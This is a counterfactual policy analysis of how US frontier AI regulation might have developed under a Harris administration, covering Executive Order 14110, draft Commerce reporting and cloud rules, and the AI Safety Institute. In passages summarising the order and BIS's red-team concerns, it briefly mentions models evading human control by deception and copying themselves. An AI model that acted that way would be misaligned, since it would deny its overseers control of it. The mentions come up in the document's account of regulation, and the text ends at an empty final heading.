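# US frontier AI policy if the Biden-era course had continued after 2024

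## US frontier AI policy at the end of 2024 and the assumptions of the comparison

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110) on 30 October 2023, and US policy on the most capable AI models rested mostly on it until Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The order required the Commerce Department to collect information from the companies that build these models, write guidance on testing them, and find out which foreigners were renting American computers to train them. Much of this work was still in draft when Trump revoked the order. If Vice President Kamala Harris had won the November 2024 election, her officials would have inherited the drafts. The question is what they would have done with them, and how much difference it would have made by October 2026.

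Judging from the record, Harris would probably have kept Biden's order, turned at least some of the draft reporting duties into binding rules, and continued testing new models with their developers' consent. Congress would probably not have passed a general AI law. This scenario is the "continued course", and the path the federal government took under Trump is the "actual course". On the continued course, Washington would have known more about what the companies were building, but the order gave officials no power to hold a model back. It is far less certain whether better information would have changed much in practice.

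### What Biden's order asked of the Commerce Department

A frontier model is, loosely, a general-purpose AI system at the edge of what anyone can build at the time. Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* puts the size of such systems at tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or more. Biden's executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), uses a more precise term, "dual-use foundation model". This means a model of that size that is trained on broad data, is useful in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and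 evading human control by deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

Nobody can observe those abilities in a model that does not exist yet, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters, meaning machines wired together in one data centre, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size running at its maximum speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, but real clusters run well below their maximum and would need longer.

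Commerce had three main jobs:

- Within 90 days, require reports from developers and cluster owners. Developers had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights (the parameters themselves, which anyone who steals them can run), how they guarded those weights, and the results of their own red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Cluster owners had to report location and total computing power.
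- Within 270 days, issue guidelines for safe development and for red-teaming.
- Propose regulations that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models, and make foreign resellers of their services check who the customers are.

The first job went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls and surveys industry. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry. Conservative critics called this use an abuse of a law written for emergencies. The guidelines went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards and cannot force a company to follow them. Commerce then set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST to test advanced models. Harris announced it in Britain in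 November 2023. No statute established the institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Orders, rules and statutes

A valid executive order has the force of law, and a president can issue one without waiting for Congress, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one policy through four presidents. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their workers that they need not join a union, Bill Clinton reversed that in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. EO 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it in subsection 2(ggg) of an order that cancelled dozens of others, according to the notes to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter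 119*. Revocation did not by itself undo what agencies had already done, so Trump signed another order the same month, printed in the Federal Register (2025), which told three White House advisers to review every action taken under EO 14110.

A regulation, or rule, takes longer to make and to remove. The agency publishes a proposal, considers public comments and publishes a final rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later. Repeal requires the same steps, but only once the rule is final. A new president can freeze an unfinished rule on the first day, and the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) lists six presidents who ordered such a freeze after taking over from the other party: Reagan, Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden.

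An agency with "good cause" can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and take comments afterwards rather than beforehand. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* describes this procedure, which matters for any estimate of how quickly a Harris administration could have acted.

A statute lasts longest because agencies must obey it until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. "Codifying" an office such as the AI Safety Institute means writing it into a statute, so that no later president can abolish it by order.

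### Where things stood on 20 January 2025

The list leaves out export controls on chips, which researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, expected to continue under either candidate.

Finished:

- July 2023: leading developers accept voluntary White House commitments on safety and security, with no legal force.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs EO 14110.
- November 2023: Harris announces the AI Safety Institute.
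- By summer 2024: the institute has a partnership agreement with its British counterpart, UK AISI.

Half-finished:

- 28 January 2024: deadline for Commerce to start requiring reports; a year later the order's interim thresholds still apply.
- January 2024: Commerce proposes the cloud rule, on foreign customers of US cloud companies; no final rule follows.
- September 2024: BIS proposes the reporting rule, with quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners; no final rule follows.
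- Late 2024: the institute tests new models before release, by agreement with their developers.
- November 2024: bills to codify the institute are out of committee in both chambers, according to Mintz's *AI Under a Second Trump Administration*, a law firm's newsletter; the Congress ends on 3 January 2025 without passing them.

Not begun:

- A federal statute on the safety of frontier models. Members of Congress had plenty of proposals, and none became law.
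- A duty to hand a model to the government for testing before release. No draft rule contained one.
- A licence for training or releasing a large model. No agency had proposed one.

Most of the important policies were in the middle group, where the choice of president matters most. Trump could end them without repealing any final rules. Harris could have left them in place, and no incoming team would have frozen the draft rules. Her administration would still have had to finish those drafts, and Commerce had already spent a year on the cloud rule without finishing it.

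### Changing one election result

The comparison changes the presidential result and as little else as possible. Trump won by 312 electoral votes to 226, according to the National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results*, but he led by less than two percentage points in each of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that 229,726 more votes for Harris, split the right way across those states, would have elected her. Their 44 electoral votes would have brought her to exactly 270.

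Other things stay as they were on election day, including the statutes and judges, the AI companies and the models they had in development, and the rivals abroad. A later event may differ only if something a Harris administration would have done could have led to the difference. The weakest of these assumptions is that AI would have advanced at the same pace. Reporting requirements like those in draft would hardly have slowed it, but small changes in who releases what, and when, can add up over two years, which is a long time in this field.

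Congress is harder to hold fixed, because voters choose it on the same day as the president. Republicans went from 49 Senate seats to 53 by taking four from the Democratic side. They won West Virginia by 41 percentage points, Montana by 7.1, Ohio by 3.6 and Pennsylvania by 0.2. With a Democratic vice president to break ties, Democrats and their allied independents would have needed 50 seats for control, and they finished three short with 47.

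If Harris had won the presidency, Democrats would probably have held their Senate seat in Pennsylvania. Had she carried the state, its Democratic senator would very likely have won too, since no Republican won a Senate seat in any state she did carry. Holding Ohio would have taken about twice the swing needed to elect Harris. For a third seat, Democrats would have had to hold Montana or unseat a Republican in a state such as Texas, where the margin was 8.5 points. (Nebraska was closer, at 6.7 points, but the challenger there was an independent.) The swing needed to elect Harris would not have been enough for that. The most likely Senate under her is therefore Republican by 52 to 48, and a fair estimate of the chance of Republican control is better than nine in ten.

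Republicans won the House by 220 seats to 215, according to the Washington Examiner's *The 10 congressional races in history with the slimmest margins of victory* (2024). Three more seats would have given Democrats the majority. Inside Elections' *The 7,309-Vote Election* adds up the margins of the three closest Republican wins: 799 votes in Iowa's 1st district, 2,448 in Colorado's 8th and 4,062 in Pennsylvania's 7th. Each margin was about one percentage point or less.

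Control of the House depends on where Harris's extra votes come from. If they are part of a national shift of nearly two points, and House candidates also benefit from it, Democrats gain all three seats and have 218. If they come only from the three decisive states, Iowa and Colorado stay Republican and the majority depends on a few Pennsylvania districts. Some voters also split their tickets, and Democrats won several districts that Trump carried. Those candidates had already run ahead of Harris and might have gained little from her extra votes. The odds perhaps lean slightly towards a Democratic House, but no argument about AI policy should depend on it.

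With a Republican Senate, no AI statute would have passed without Republican votes. Brookings, writing before the election, expected a Harris administration to be limited to existing executive powers unless Congress acted. Congress would also have had trouble undoing what she did with those powers. Under the Congressional Review Act, both houses can use a fast procedure to cancel a final rule, but the president has to sign the resolution. The Congressional Research Service observes that a president would very likely veto a resolution against her own administration's rule, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

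Agency rules are most vulnerable through their funding. Congress can add a clause to a spending bill that forbids an agency to spend money on finishing or enforcing a particular rule, and a president may feel unable to veto the bill. Such a clause normally lapses at the end of the fiscal year. In January 2025, a Republican Senate majority would have found this tool more useful than the Congressional Review Act.

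### Evidence about a world that did not happen

Unlike a forecast, an account of the continued course can never be checked against events, so it can only be tested indirectly, one link of the argument at a time. The tests are whether officials said they would take a given step, whether they had the legal power to take it, how long similar work took, and whether companies cooperated when the government asked. Each kind of evidence tends to be biased in its own direction.

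Candidates promise more than they intend to work for, and even a promise kept on paper can come to nothing. In his first week in office, Obama signed an order that his administration presented as the first step in closing the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay, but the camp was still open when the Congressional Research Service cited the case in 2024. Trump, by contrast, vowed to rescind EO 14110 "on day one" and did. But a promise to cancel something is much easier to keep than a promise to build it, and Harris would mostly have had to build.

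Draft rules overstate how much regulation eventually takes effect. Agencies trim rules after public comment, miss deadlines and sometimes abandon the effort, and courts strike down part of what remains. EO 14110 gave Commerce 90 days to propose reporting requirements for cloud companies, and Commerce did so roughly on time, in January 2024, but proposing a rule is quicker than finalizing it.

The actual and hypothetical courses diverge on election day, 5 November 2024, so whatever the Commerce Department did or left undone in the eleven weeks before inauguration belongs to the actual course. Outgoing administrations often rush rules through to secure a legacy. Biden officials also knew after the election that the new president and a friendly Congress could quickly overturn a late rule. Officials expecting a Harris administration would have felt neither pressure, so the absence of a final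 rule in January 2025 is weak evidence that her Commerce Department would never have produced one.

The comparison cases differ from a continued Biden-era course in more than one respect. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on AI developers doing business in the state. The veto is limited evidence that Democratic executives avoid such duties, because Newsom governs the state where many of the companies are based, he was responding to a bill that legislators had sent him, and the bill went well beyond reporting. UK AISI is similar in purpose to the American institute but works under a different government and budget. The actual course under Trump is also a comparison case. Where Trump's officials did something that Biden's had planned, Harris's would probably have done it too, though perhaps for other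 reasons and at another time.

The records of the institute's tests, votes in Congress and company conduct are firmer evidence because they describe things that happened, though under particular conditions. A company that let the government test its models in 2024 may have done so partly because it expected binding rules, and nobody can say how long it would have kept cooperating willingly once those rules arrived. Hindsight can distort judgments about the AI incidents of 2026. Anyone who knows which systems failed can easily imagine an official asking about them in time, but that official would have had to pick them out from reports on every large model and cluster in the country.

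## What Harris, her campaign and Biden officials said they would do

### Harris as vice president

Harris began taking a public part in AI policy in May 2023, when she met the chief executives of AI companies. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023), she listed threats to safety and security alongside threats to civil rights, privacy and trust in democracy. She also recalled working to protect older people from online scammers when she was California's attorney general.

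Two months later Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the first set of promises in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They agreed, among other things, to report vulnerabilities in their models and to keep the models secure. By November the number of companies had grown to 15. In *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the White House credited Harris's May meeting with leading to the commitments. It published this on the day of her major speech in London, so it had a reason to give her generous credit. Still, she was involved early in a scheme that relied on the companies' consent.

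In the same month as the first commitments, Harris also met with consumer, labor and civil rights leaders. She told them that choosing between innovation and protecting Americans was a "false choice", according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023).

Harris's fullest statement is her London speech of 1 November 2023, published as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She gave it at the US embassy two days after Biden signed EO 14110 and the day before she joined Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit. People in the field often call AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons "existential" threats because they could endanger humanity as a whole. Harris agreed that such threats were profound and required global action, but she also applied the word to harms to individuals. She asked whether it was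 not existential for an old man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, for a woman to have an abusive partner threaten her with deepfake photographs, or for a young father to go to prison because of biased facial recognition. She argued that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risks to humanity, communities and individuals.

The speech also contains the best evidence that Harris wanted binding rules. She called the voluntary commitments "an initial step" with more to come, arguing that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, their communities and democracy. She said that she and Biden would work with Congress to codify AI and privacy protections. In the meantime, she said, the government could enforce existing consumer protection and privacy laws, which already applied to AI companies.

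It is harder to say what the "false choice" line committed Harris to. It fits any measure that places little burden on a company, such as reporting on a training run or letting officials test a model without delaying its launch. But if a test found something alarming a week before release, and the company wanted to launch while the testers wanted more time, a president would have to choose between them. We can't tell from the 2023 speeches which Harris would have chosen.

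### The platform and the campaign

The 2024 Democratic platform is weaker evidence of Harris's plans than her speeches. The party finalized the text in July, before Biden left the race, according to *What the Democratic and Republican Parties Say About Tech Policy* (Tech Policy Press, 2024). *The 2024 Democratic Party platform features a lot of Joe Biden* (Cohen and Bradner, CNN, 2024) notes that the platform was not binding and that the party had not updated it for its new candidate. The AI section still describes what Democrats would do in "President Biden's second term".

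The Democratic Party's platform had a seven-paragraph section on AI, under a heading about children online, data privacy and competition, in a part that promised to hold Big Tech accountable. GZERO Media, an outlet that covers international politics, missed this section when it reviewed the platform after the convention and counted three mentions of AI. The section covers discrimination in housing and health care, workers' say in how employers use AI, and fraud with cloned voices. It also covers the AI Safety Institute, which the party wanted to fund so that it could develop ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities.

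The table lists the main promises from the platform alongside those made in London. The last column is inferred from the legal position at the start of 2025.

| Promise | Where | What Harris would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers submit safety test results to the government | London speech | A rule under existing powers |
| Invest in the AI Safety Institute | Platform | Money from Congress |
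| Ban voice impersonations | Platform | Probably a statute, for a general ban |
| Add protections in health care, finance, education, housing and transportation | Platform | Rules and guidance from many agencies |
| Codify AI and privacy protections | London speech | A statute |

Only the first two rows deal with the most capable models, and all the platform offers there is money for an office that cannot compel anyone. In *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for binding safety law, welcomed the investment but argued that each company could still ignore the resulting guidelines, and that apart from the voice ban the party seemed to have no means of enforcing anything. This is a fair reading of the seven paragraphs but a less fair account of Democratic policy in 2024, since BIS proposed its reporting rule a few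 weeks later.

Harris said very little about AI during the campaign. In her acceptance speech in August, she promised to lead the world "into the future on space and artificial intelligence" and to make sure that America beat China in the competition for the century. The line contained no safety policy, but that is normal for a convention speech, and she had been the candidate for only about a month. Still, how little she said suggests that she did not expect the subject to win votes, and a president who has not campaigned on an issue cannot claim a mandate for it when Congress is reluctant.

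### What analysts expected

Forecasters, including the law firm Mintz, mostly expected Harris to continue Biden's AI policy. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told GZERO Media that she had been personally involved in setting up the AI Safety Institute and that he expected her to continue that leadership as president. Brookings' *What does the 2024 election mean for the future of AI governance?* (2024) found a surprising overlap between the aims of the first Trump administration and those of Biden's, but expected the election to strongly influence AI guardrails. Chatham House, the London think tank, saw the candidates converging on security and competition with China. Bhaskar Chakravorti wrote in Built In that he expected Harris's ties to Silicon Valley to make her cautious in dealing with it.

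These forecasters were all looking at the same executive order and the same few speeches, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent predictions would be. Chakravorti's point adds more because it concerns something other than Harris's stated policy. It is also at odds with her London speech, in which she warned about companies that put profit first.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called EO 14110 an "overzealous" attempt to act alone, in the Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. He thought the White House should not have tried to make AI law by executive decree. He has a point about the reporting duties, which were compulsory and rested on the Defense Production Act rather than on any law about AI. His objection is much weaker against the AI Safety Institute, which companies dealt with voluntarily,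 and against the parts of the order that directed federal agencies' own operations.

Harris would have faced Thierer's argument constantly. The Senate would probably have been Republican, so she would have had to do more by executive action than Biden did, and each step would have given Republicans another example of government by decree. She could have replied that Congress was free to write the law itself, but that would not have won votes for an agency's budget.

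By contrast, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that the government acted as "chief enabler" of American AI firms under both Biden and Trump, partly through regulatory inaction. Thierer and AI Now can both be partly right. The order was very broad, as Thierer complained, but it did not stop any company from training or releasing anything.

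### Biden officials before and after they left office

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, gave an unusually full account of the administration's approach on 9 December 2024, 42 days before it left office. In the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he called the approach a "light touch" and said there was "no binding anything" from the AI Safety Institute. He compared AI safety standards to those of the early railroads, which had many accidents until companies and government agreed on standards. Accidents then fell, and trains ran faster. Harris made the same argument when she called the choice between safety and innovation a "false choice".

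Buchanan sounded much milder than Harris had in London. His audience explains the difference at least as much as any cooling on regulation within the administration in the intervening year. In December he was speaking to a group that included people who would deal with the Trump administration, and he was trying to save the institute by presenting it as no threat to Republicans. He told his host that he expected "far more continuity than not" under Trump, with disagreements over how AI applied to domestic agencies. An official preparing for a Harris presidency would have had less reason to stress how little the government was demanding. Buchanan also left out the draft reporting rule, which was certainly meant to be binding.

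He said the administration had completed every deliverable in EO 14110 on time. The cloud rule was still only a proposal, but it counted as complete because the order had asked Commerce for a proposal. Officials who measure progress this way feel less pressure to finish a rule than its drafters might hope.

In his last weeks, Buchanan still wanted to work on electricity for data centers and controls on advanced chips. In September 2024 the White House chief of staff, the national security adviser and the head of the National Economic Council met AI chief executives, data center builders and utilities to find out what was holding up construction. Staff then helped speed up permits. The same small group of people would have had to push through any new policy on testing models.

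In Ezra Klein's *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025), an interview published in the New York Times that March, after he had left office, he said that his team had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive only after its time and that the next team would have to address. Former officials have an obvious motive for saying this, but he had told the CSIS audience much the same while still in his job, saying that the foundation was there and that many of the vital decisions were still to come. It therefore counts as a view the White House held at the time. Had the Biden-era course continued, Harris's team would have inherited an agenda with the hardest items left open.

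His later interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, dates from late 2025 and needs more careful handling, though some of it describes positions he already held in government. He said he had always wanted tougher controls on chips for China and would have liked to do "even more, even faster". He would have restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, earlier than December 2024 and strengthened enforcement. He rejected the argument that the government was incapable of enforcing such controls because BIS was chronically short of money. The argument also applies to the reporting rule, which BIS would have run.

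Other parts are hindsight, so they cannot show what Harris's officials would have planned in January 2025. Buchanan said that if he were still in government, he would be pressing the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to use each new commercial model soon after its release, and the models he named came out in late 2025. He also conceded that the technology was not ready in 2023 and 2024 for reorganizing the intelligence agencies around AI. The host, Jordan Schneider, reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had wondered about stopping foreign sales of chipmaking equipment to China from the beginning by extending US rules to foreign-made machines. That account is second-hand, and it also concerns chips.

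Buchanan's account also calls for caution because he now advises Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies, as he disclosed. In addition, he worked in the White House, while the draft rules and the AI Safety Institute belonged to the Commerce Department under Secretary Gina Raimondo. His account is therefore good evidence of the president's priorities but weaker evidence of how close Commerce was to finishing its rules.

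### Catastrophic risk or everyday harm

In London, Harris refused to choose between putting catastrophic risk first and putting civil rights, jobs and consumer harm first, and she would have refused as president too. But her staff would have had limited time and she could have asked Congress for only so many favors, so her administration would have had to choose in practice.

There is a reasonable case that Harris and her party took catastrophic risk seriously. Harris announced the AI Safety Institute, and the party promised to fund its work on dangerous capabilities. Some Democrats in Congress wanted to go further. According to the Center for AI Policy, Senators Blumenthal, Reed, Klobuchar and Hickenlooper accepted the need for mandatory third-party evaluations. The center also quoted Representative Beyer as saying that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to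 ignore.

The evidence that Harris would have focused on everyday harms comes more directly from her own record. She had worked on them as attorney general, and she called in civil rights and labor leaders to discuss AI. In London she dwelt on examples of everyday harm and gave bioweapons and cyberattacks a single sentence. People who had advised her and Biden on technology had similar priorities. Alondra Nelson, who had led the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and another former White House adviser wrote Tech Policy Press' *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency* (2024), which attacked Trump's pledge to repeal the order. The order itself also emphasized everyday harms. Buchanan described it as covering areas from health care to hiring to housing, with some national security "but not a ton". Most of the security policy went into a separate memorandum in October 2024,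 and one panelist at the CSIS event thought the two documents read like the work of different administrations.

Harris herself would probably have paid more attention to everyday harms from AI than to catastrophic risk (roughly a 70 percent chance), barring an AI disaster that changed her mind. Work on catastrophic risk would still have continued, because it already had its own offices and most of it could go on without the president's involvement.

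The two priorities require very different staff. Testing whether models can help with bioweapons or hacking takes a small number of rare specialists, who would have worked mainly in the AI Safety Institute, BIS and the Energy Department. Protecting patients, tenants and job applicants takes lawyers and analysts in every agency that deals with them. The administration had already begun hiring on that scale. Buchanan said it hired probably more than a thousand people across many agencies in 2023 and 2024. A Harris White House that cared most about everyday harm would have hired more people across the agencies and kept the specialist offices at roughly their existing size.

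The difference would have been greater in Congress. A president focused on catastrophic risk would have used her influence to codify the institute and protect the reporting rule, while one focused on everyday harm would have used it on children's privacy and cloned voices, where voters can picture the victims more easily and Republican support is easier to find. Judging by what she said and did up to 2024, Harris would have objected if Senate Republicans had attached a clause blocking the reporting rule to a spending bill she needed to sign, but she would probably have given up the rule before she gave up money for child care or health insurance.

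## What the two draft Commerce rules would have required

BIS published the draft reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 and gave the public a month to comment. The rule would have added one section to the regulations under which BIS already surveyed industries that matter to defense. The draft cloud rule, the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), had come out in January. It was much longer and dealt mainly with foreign hackers who rent American servers. Only one of its eleven sections was chiefly about training AI models.

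### Who would have had to report to BIS

Under the reporting rule, a company would have had to notify BIS if it was doing either of two things, or planned to do so within six months:

- training a model in a run of more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquiring, building or otherwise coming into possession of a computing cluster that has networking faster than 300 gigabits a second between its machines and could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second when training AI.

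BIS counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It measured a cluster's speed "without sparsity", ignoring the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. The duty to notify depended only on these numbers. The draft repeated EO 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but a company would not have had to decide whether its model was dangerous before notifying BIS.

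The reporting duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. An American company would have had to report a training run even if the data center was abroad. Universities and nonprofit research centers could also count as companies.

The thresholds differed somewhat from the interim ones in EO 14110. As printed in the Federal Register, the order covered clusters with networking above 100 gigabits a second inside a single data center. BIS raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits a second, which would have excluded some slower clusters. It also dropped the single-data-center condition, so companies that linked several buildings with fast enough connections might have had to report them as one cluster. BIS left models trained mainly on biological data, for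 which the order set a lower threshold, to a separate survey.

Another change could have weakened the rule. The order counted the computing power used to train a model, while the draft counted the computing power used in a "training run". BIS's definition of training included later stages, such as adjusting a model's behavior with human feedback, but the draft had no instructions for adding the stages together. A company that used 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations in each of two stages could have argued that it had nothing to report. BIS would probably have rejected that argument, and it could have ruled it out with one sentence in the final text.

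BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds when it published the draft, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It noted that no or almost no models then in use had reached the training threshold, so in practice the rule would have applied to the next generation of models. It estimated that compliance would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two weeks of one person's time per quarter. BIS expected the number of companies to grow, though it could have limited the growth by raising the thresholds.

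### The survey of January 2024

BIS had already asked for this kind of information once. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in EO 14110, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reported the same day that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said at a Stanford event that the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to make companies disclose models trained with a great deal of computing power. The White House announced that month that Commerce had begun to require reports. When the draft rule appeared in September, the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) concluded that this announcement had apparently referred to the survey.

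BIS sent the survey without waiting for a new rule on AI, so Harris's officials could probably have sent another before the draft rule was finished. But a survey covers only one moment and reaches only the companies that BIS knows to ask. The rule would have required companies to report without being asked, including any that BIS had overlooked. Companies that had completed the survey would have had to report only what had changed since. BIS did not disclose in the draft how many companies had received the survey or what they had answered.

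### The quarterly notice and the questions that followed

Companies would have had to send BIS notices by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each notice would have covered the quarter that had just ended and the company's plans for the six months after the due date. It would have been only an email identifying the activities. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one, and could have asked for more time to clarify. The draft set no deadline for BIS to send its questions.

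The questions had to cover the subjects from EO 14110 (training plans, weights and red-team results), including how the company protected its training against sophisticated attackers and what it had done to make the model safer. They also had to cover "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security. Under that heading, BIS could have asked when a company meant to release a model, whether its own staff were already using it, or whether it had caused an accident, but it did not have to. The draft listed no questions about clusters, although the order required reports on them too, so BIS would have had to add those questions itself.

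BIS singled out four dangers in explaining why it wanted red-team results: a model could help terrorists and other private groups obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, help someone influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. But companies would have had to report only the tests they had run. A developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons could truthfully have answered that it had no results. BIS would then have learned of the omission, which outsiders could easily miss, but it could not have used the rule to require the test.

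The answers would normally have stayed confidential, because the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish or disclose such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. The draft also contained no arrangement for passing the answers to the AI Safety Institute, although the institute and BIS both belonged to the Commerce Department. BIS described the information as extremely sensitive and asked the public how to collect and store it. A file on how every leading American developer guards its weights would have been a prime target for foreign spies.

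### One model through the calendar

Suppose a company owns a cluster with a maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations a second and uses it to train a model that just reaches the threshold. At full speed the run would take:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

At 40 percent of the maximum, a more realistic speed, the run would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

A company could therefore have started and finished a reportable run between two filing dates. BIS would have had advance notice of such a run only from the company's six-month plans, because the report on the past quarter would have arrived after the training was over. The filing dates are at most 92 days apart, so any run longer than that would have been under way on at least one of them.

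A company could also have trained a reportable model on a cluster too small to report. A cluster with a maximum speed of 0.4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 72 days.

Now suppose that the 29-day run starts on 5 August and ends on 3 September, and that the company releases the model on 10 October. When BIS first hears of it depends on when the company made its plans:

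| When the company plans the run | First notice due | State of the model on that date |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 April | 15 April | 112 days before training starts |
| Between 16 April and 15 July | 15 July | 21 days before training starts |
| After 15 July | 15 October | 42 days after training ends, 5 days after release |

Late notices like the one in the last row would probably have been uncommon. A company that needs a new cluster has to plan for it long in advance, and the cluster itself would have required a notice. Late notice matters more for a company with spare computing power, which can decide on a large run and begin within weeks.

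BIS would have received test results later than plans. Suppose the company planned its run in May, notified BIS on 15 July and received questions two weeks later, on 29 July. Its answers are due on 28 August, six days before training ends. They can describe the company's security but can't include red-team results for the finished model. The next notice is due on 15 October. If BIS again takes two weeks to send questions, the answers with the test results are due on 28 November, seven weeks after the release.

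BIS might have avoided this delay by instructing companies in July to send test results as soon as they had them, since EO 14110 called for information "on an ongoing basis". But the rule as drafted set no deadline based on a model's release date. Harris's officials would usually have known months ahead that a large model was coming, but they would still have relied mostly on the AI Safety Institute's voluntary tests to find out what it could do before its release.

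If the company had no further runs or clusters to report after October, it would have had to confirm this to BIS by email for seven quarters in a row, starting on 15 January and ending on 15 July of the following year. A new qualifying run would have restarted the count. These emails would have kept BIS informed about developers that pause between generations of models, and would have taken those developers very little effort.

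### Customer checks under the cloud rule

Most of the cloud rule came from a Trump policy that predated Biden's order, EO 14110. Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. Commerce asked for suggestions that September and received 21 comments. EO 14110 added the duties concerning AI training and foreign resellers, and Commerce combined everything in one draft. Harris could have presented the customer checks, but not the reporting rule, as Trump's own policy.

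The draft would have applied to American companies that offer processing power, storage or networks on which customers run their own software, including through free trials. Commerce counted about 25 main providers but allowed for as many as 1,837 businesses, in case every American telecommunications reseller also resold cloud services. Its estimates of the yearly cost ran from $270,672 to $171.7 million, a range wide enough to show that officials did not know how many businesses the rule would cover.

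Each provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification program, a procedure for finding out who its customers are. It would first have had to determine whether the customer and its beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner was anyone who substantially controlled the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. If all were American, the rest of the rule would not have applied to the account. Otherwise, the provider would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses used to reach the account, and verify the foreign customer's identity before opening the account.

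Providers could have verified customers through documents or other methods, as long as they could form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Commerce decided not to require national identity numbers because it considered that unduly burdensome. The program would also have had to set out when the provider would refuse, restrict or close an account whose holder it could not identify. Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after a customer closed or last used an account.

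Providers would have certified to Commerce every year that their programs met the standard. Each certification would have included the provider's number of customers, a list of its foreign resellers, the number of foreign customers' accounts it had not verified, and a description of how it detected large training runs. Providers would normally have handed over customers' names only when investigators asked for them. The checks would have helped officials trace a suspect account but would not have given them a register of everyone renting American computers.

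Foreign resellers, which rent computing power from an American company and rent it out again, would have had to make the same checks, and the American provider would have been responsible for seeing that they did. If Commerce asked for a copy of a reseller's program, the provider would have had ten days to supply it. If the provider knew that a reseller had not corrected its failings, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship. Commerce did not count a foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company as an American provider, so a customer renting from such a subsidiary might have escaped the checks unless the subsidiary was reselling its parent's services.

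Providers could have asked for an exemption from the customer checks if they had a good program for deterring abuse. The program would have had to look for and respond to "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. The commerce secretary would have decided after consulting defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence officials, and could have revoked the exemption at any time. Cooperation with investigators and membership in an industry group that shared information about threats would have counted in a provider's favor. Exempt providers would still have had to report on AI training.

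The Department of Commerce expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule on customer checks. If Harris's officials had published that rule in July 2025, the checks might not have been fully in force until July 2026. Commerce discussed this lead time for the identification programs and foreign resellers, so the AI reports could have started earlier. The reporting rule had no comparable lead time.

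### Reports on foreign training runs

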